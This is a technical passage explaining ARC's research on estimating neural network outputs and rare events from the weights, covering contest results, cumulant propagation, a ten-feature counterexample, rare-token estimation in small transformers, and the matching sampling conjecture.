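The implementations differ, so exact agreement would be a coincidence, but the improvements have the right order of magnitude.

### The organizers' prediction

When ARC announced the contest, it strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely. One contest cannot refute this prediction, because the best possible algorithm may not be among the entries. Wu and colleagues believe that someone can develop a sample-free method whose error does not grow with depth. ARC also had a research interest in sample-free methods, and it wrote in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it was less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

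So far, the evidence at large depth goes against the prediction. At 256 × 32, every sample-free estimator that contestants documented in detail did worse than structured sampling, even when its constants were fitted to similar networks. The leading Phase 1 score after the final public update was considerably better than any documented method's, but the contestant behind it had not published the method, so the score isn't evidence for either side.

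The Phase 2 result is strong evidence for cumulant methods in wide networks, but much weaker evidence about how they handle depth. The organizers changed the network to suit cumulant methods, and no one has published a test of 504aldo's estimator at fixed width and increasing depth. Cipo's method has the best measured depth exponent, at 2.21, while sampling's is zero.

There is still room for a better method. Pepper found that a sample-free calculation at 256 × 32 would be 4.7 times as accurate as sampling with the same amount of arithmetic if it had the true means and covariances at every layer. Contestants obtained those values by running each network on a very large number of random inputs, and none has published a way to calculate them accurately enough from the weights.

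## What changes when the weights are trained

The bounds on cumulants over inputs assume independent random weights, but training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data. A trained network can combine its neurons in a way that makes high-order cumulants large. An estimate that uses only the first few orders can then fail completely. In practice, means and covariances describe the typical outputs of small trained classifiers well, but Gaussian extrapolation has given poor estimates for rare outputs of small language models.

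### The cancellation that training can undo

The error bound for cumulant propagation relies on random weights, which make the errors $\Delta_j$ in one layer's estimated means largely cancel in the next, leaving an average squared error of $\tfrac2n\sum_j\Delta_j^2$. Now suppose that row $i$ of the weight matrix keeps its usual squared length of 2 but points in the same direction as the errors. Then

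$$\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\Delta_j\Big)^2 = 2\sum_j \Delta_j^2,$$

which is $n$ times larger. A single layer like this would cancel the benefit of raising $K$ by one.

Gradient descent makes some alignment likely. The update to $W_{ij}$ on a training example is proportional to the activation $x_j$, so each step adds a multiple of an activation vector to the row. After many steps, the rows depend on the activations they multiply. The random-weight proof then no longer rules out that the rows align with an estimator's errors, though they don't necessarily do so.

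### A neuron that fires only when ten features coincide

A constructed example shows how bad the failure can be. It has ten independent features, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. For every non-empty subset of the features, one neuron outputs the product of the features in that subset. This gives 1,023 neurons, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Any two of them are uncorrelated, because the product of their outputs equals the output of a third neuron, which has mean 0.

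Suppose the next neuron $z$ adds up all 1,023 values, each with weight $1/\sqrt{1023}$. The product $(1+s_1)(1+s_2)\cdots(1+s_{10})$, where the $s_i$ are the features, expands to 1 plus the unweighted sum of these values. It equals 1,024 if every feature is $+1$ and 0 otherwise, so the unweighted sum is either 1,023 or $-1$. After weighting, $z$ is about 32 on one input in 1,024 and about $-0.03$ on all the others.

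Covariance propagation cannot detect this. It sees uncorrelated neurons and squared weights that add up to 1, so it treats $z$ as a standard Gaussian. It would give the same answer if we chose the sign of each weight at random, and in that case the answer would be good:

| | Gaussian estimate | Random signs | All weights positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of $z$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical size of the skewness | 0 | 0.08 | 32 |
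| Mean of $\max(z,0)$ | 0.40 | about 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Probability that $z>10$ | $8\times10^{-24}$ | almost always 0 | 0.001 |

The difference comes from the third cumulants. Whenever one neuron's output is the product of two others, the three values multiply to 1 on every input, so their joint third cumulant is 1. There are 174,251 such triples. Their contributions mostly cancel when the signs are random, but all add when the weights are positive.

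Tracking a few more orders would not fix the estimate. With positive weights, the cumulant of order $k$ is roughly $32^{k-2}$ for the first several orders, so the cumulants grow with the order. Even with the exact skewness and excess kurtosis, the three-term tail formula gives a probability of only about $10^{-16}$ that $z>10$. It is far more useful to know that the neuron fires when ten independent features are all $+1$, which has probability $(1/2)^{10}$.

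### Means and covariances in trained classifiers

Training is unlikely to produce exactly that network, so we need evidence about how far ordinary trained networks depart from a Gaussian. Fischer and colleagues showed that, starting from jointly Gaussian pre-activations, the Gaussian description still holds if the weights are of order $1/\sqrt n$, the correlations between neurons are of order $1/n$, and the next weight matrix produces nearly uncorrelated neurons. The ten-feature network does not contradict this result, because its neurons do not come from jointly Gaussian pre-activations.

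The next experiments tested the approximation on trained networks. In the first task, the inputs came from four Gaussian clusters at the corners of a square, with diagonally opposite clusters in the same class. The mean and covariance of each cluster were propagated through 50 networks, and the predicted output distribution was compared with the real one. The predictions were somewhat worse for trained networks than for random ones, and worse in deeper networks, but the discrepancy stayed small.

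The second task was MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Mean squared error depends only on the mean and covariance of the outputs for each class. Fischer and colleagues could therefore train a network on the propagated statistics alone, without running individual images through it. They compared three ways of training networks of width 100, always testing on real images:

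| Training method | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on real images | about 94% or more |
| Ordinary training on samples from a Gaussian fitted to each digit | 2.4 points lower |
| Training on propagated means and covariances | 3.3 points lower |

Most of the loss came from replacing the images with Gaussians. Treating the hidden layers as Gaussian too added only 0.9 points to the loss. The paper therefore concludes that higher cumulants matter mainly at the input layer.

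In another task, the two classes had identical means and covariances but opposite third cumulants. Training on means and covariances alone gave chance-level accuracy. Including the third cumulants of the data in the first layer raised accuracy close to the 96% that ordinary training achieved. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, training on Gaussian statistics reached 37.6% accuracy, slightly better than the 34.8% from ordinary training. Both figures are poor for image classification, so this result is weak evidence about networks that classify photographs well.

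These results are good evidence that a Gaussian description can capture typical behavior after training. They are weaker evidence about what an ordinary network does internally, because the MNIST comparison shows that a network can classify digits using means and covariances, but one trained on images may also use other information. Accuracy is also insensitive to rare events, so a neuron that misfires on one input in a million would not change any of these figures.

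### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton studied rare outputs in transformer language models with one, two and four layers. These models read a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a score called a logit. Wu and Hilton drew input tokens independently from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 rare tokens and asked how often each would get the highest logit.

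They compared four methods, two based on importance sampling and two on extrapolating from the model's activations:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes helpful tokens more likely at each position separately, using the gradient of the target token's logit.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through input sequences, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.
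- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's final activation vector on $n$ random inputs and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and recombines them into $n^2$ artificial vectors, then counts how many would produce the target token.
- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, with a few adjustable constants.

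From the 65,536 model runs, QLD can in principle get about 4 billion artificial vectors, enough to register a one-in-a-billion event. But it assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent, and the ten-feature example shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. GLD was barely better than using one optimal constant for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. So in trained networks, as in the random ones tested later, fitting a Gaussian to samples estimated rare events poorly.

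The ranking depends partly on the scoring. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, Wu and Hilton used the loss

$$\frac pq-\ln\frac pq-1.$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so each method's outputs were first adjusted with a fitted curve. Fitting the curve requires true probabilities for other tokens, and Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have these in a real application.

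Parulekar and Liu found that, without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens and QLD tended to overestimate, especially far into the tail. They added a method based on splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. For example, six stages, each with a conditional probability of one tenth, give an overall probability of one in a million. Their version works on activation vectors drawn from a fitted distribution instead of on actual inputs. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD beat splitting because it tended to overestimate.

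The tuning runs also provide some evidence about the shape of the tails. The median loss was about five times higher when the fitted distribution was a Gaussian than when it was Student's $t$, which has heavier tails. But the activation vectors from splitting may not correspond to any real input, and all of these tests used very small models.

Importance sampling did well here because it could find inputs that produced the target tokens. As an extreme case where this fails, Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives a probability of about $2^{-256}$. They also point out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which finds bad inputs and trains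 on them. Training against an extrapolation estimate could reduce the probability of an event without finding an example of it, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation methods despite the results.

### Training on an estimate

Cumulant propagation gives an estimate that changes smoothly with the weights, so one can train a network by gradient descent on the estimate. Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training. They tested it by distillation, training one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher was a random MLP of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent using a similar amount of computation per step.

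Wu and colleagues suggest that the method may have done worse because its guarantees cover only random networks, not partly trained ones. The small widths could also be a cause, since cumulant propagation is unreliable in narrow networks even when the weights are random. The student's ratio of depth to width was one half, four times that of the contest networks on which sampling did better. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

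Training on an estimate also creates a problem that measurement alone does not, because gradient descent can lower the estimate by moving the weights to where it is too low instead of by improving the network. In the ten-feature example, changing the signs of the weights does not change the covariance-propagation estimate, so the gradient would contain no information about the event those signs create.

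### Structure, randomness and advice

Wu and colleagues propose treating trained weights as a structured part, which training selected to lower the loss, plus a random part. The algorithm could then handle the structure separately and use cumulant methods for the random part. They leave the details to future work.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests giving the estimator "advice" about which higher-order cumulants to track. A second algorithm would update this advice at every gradient step. The advice might, for instance, describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. This description would also compress the weights. ARC does not think the idea works quite as stated. If a network began by applying a hard-to-reverse function to its own weights, it might be useful to compress that function's output instead of the weights.

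The simplest case that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied in detail is a network with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. ARC does not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work here, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. It plans to supply the Hermite coefficients of the whole function from the input to the final pre-activation as advice. The cumulants are then infinite sums of products of these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sums by brute force. For less extreme widths, ARC reported in 2025 that it had made substantial progress but had no full solution.

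More realistic cases are still far off. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, includes one with 432 parameters. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on that network with a mechanistic estimate, made by reasoning from the weights. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the group did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

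### The conjecture that reasoning can match sampling

ARC pursues this program because of a much broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a second input that selects the question. The conjecture says that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator $G$, and that every $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ about as short as $\theta$ itself, such that

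$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

for every $\varepsilon>0$, within roughly the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The second input $c$ prevents a trivial solution. Without it, the explanation could simply state the answer.

An explanation is useful only if it can be found, so ARC also has a version of its claim about training. In this version, every training algorithm has a second algorithm, at most a constant factor slower, that tracks the training and produces the explanation. Wu and colleagues claim more broadly that mechanistic reasoning can match *any* estimation procedure, given how the weights came about. They call this bold because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

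The conjecture rests on an unproven intuition that a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a circuit of logic gates looks as if it should output 1 half the time, but actually does so 49% of the time. Perhaps several gates reuse the same input, and the explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only ten input bits matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation can then list those ten bits, and the estimator can check every combination. ARC's working rule for mechanistic estimators is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. If an estimator starts with a default average of zero and then checks 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs, all of which give 1, it should return $100/2^n$, whereas a sampler would return 1.

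Plain Monte Carlo may be too weak a baseline, because importance sampling and other refined methods can have much lower variance. ARC's researchers argue that mechanistic methods should beat those as well. A refined sampler is a program that takes random numbers and returns an estimate, and its average output is the answer we want. Applying the conjecture to this program, with $\varepsilon=1$, gives a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as one run of the sampler and takes about as long. They say this only *almost* follows, because the argument needs one estimator that works uniformly across different samplers.

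The reply is reasonable if the conjecture is true, but it isn't evidence for the conjecture. It also leaves open whether avoiding samples is important in itself, since refined samplers do well by exploiting structure, and one could use a mechanistic analysis to design a better sampler. So far, the comparisons that include strong samplers favor the critics. Importance sampling beat extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's transformers, and structured sampling beat the documented sample-free methods in the deepest contest networks.

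For rare events, matching plain sampling is also a very weak requirement, because always answering zero meets it whenever the probability is below about $\varepsilon^2$. ARC responds that an estimator that matches sampling on *every* network should do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. An estimator that uses this structure can sample each condition separately, with about 3 million samples in all, and multiply the results to get $10^{-18}$. It is still unknown whether trained networks have structure that an algorithm can exploit this way.

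Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analyzing the finished weights would not help. ARC proposes watching the training process instead and recording each piece of structure as it forms. This requires access to the training history, so the method might not work on a finished model from someone else.

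Finally, real inputs do not come from a known formula, and a model's weights don't determine how often people ask it for help with homework. ARC would accept using samples to learn about the input distribution, reasoning that training may have shaped the model to look safe, but nobody has optimized the outside world to look safe. In the simplest case, one would use real data to estimate the mean of a Gaussian input distribution and then calculate the model's average output from the weights. ARC has done little concrete work on realistic input distributions.
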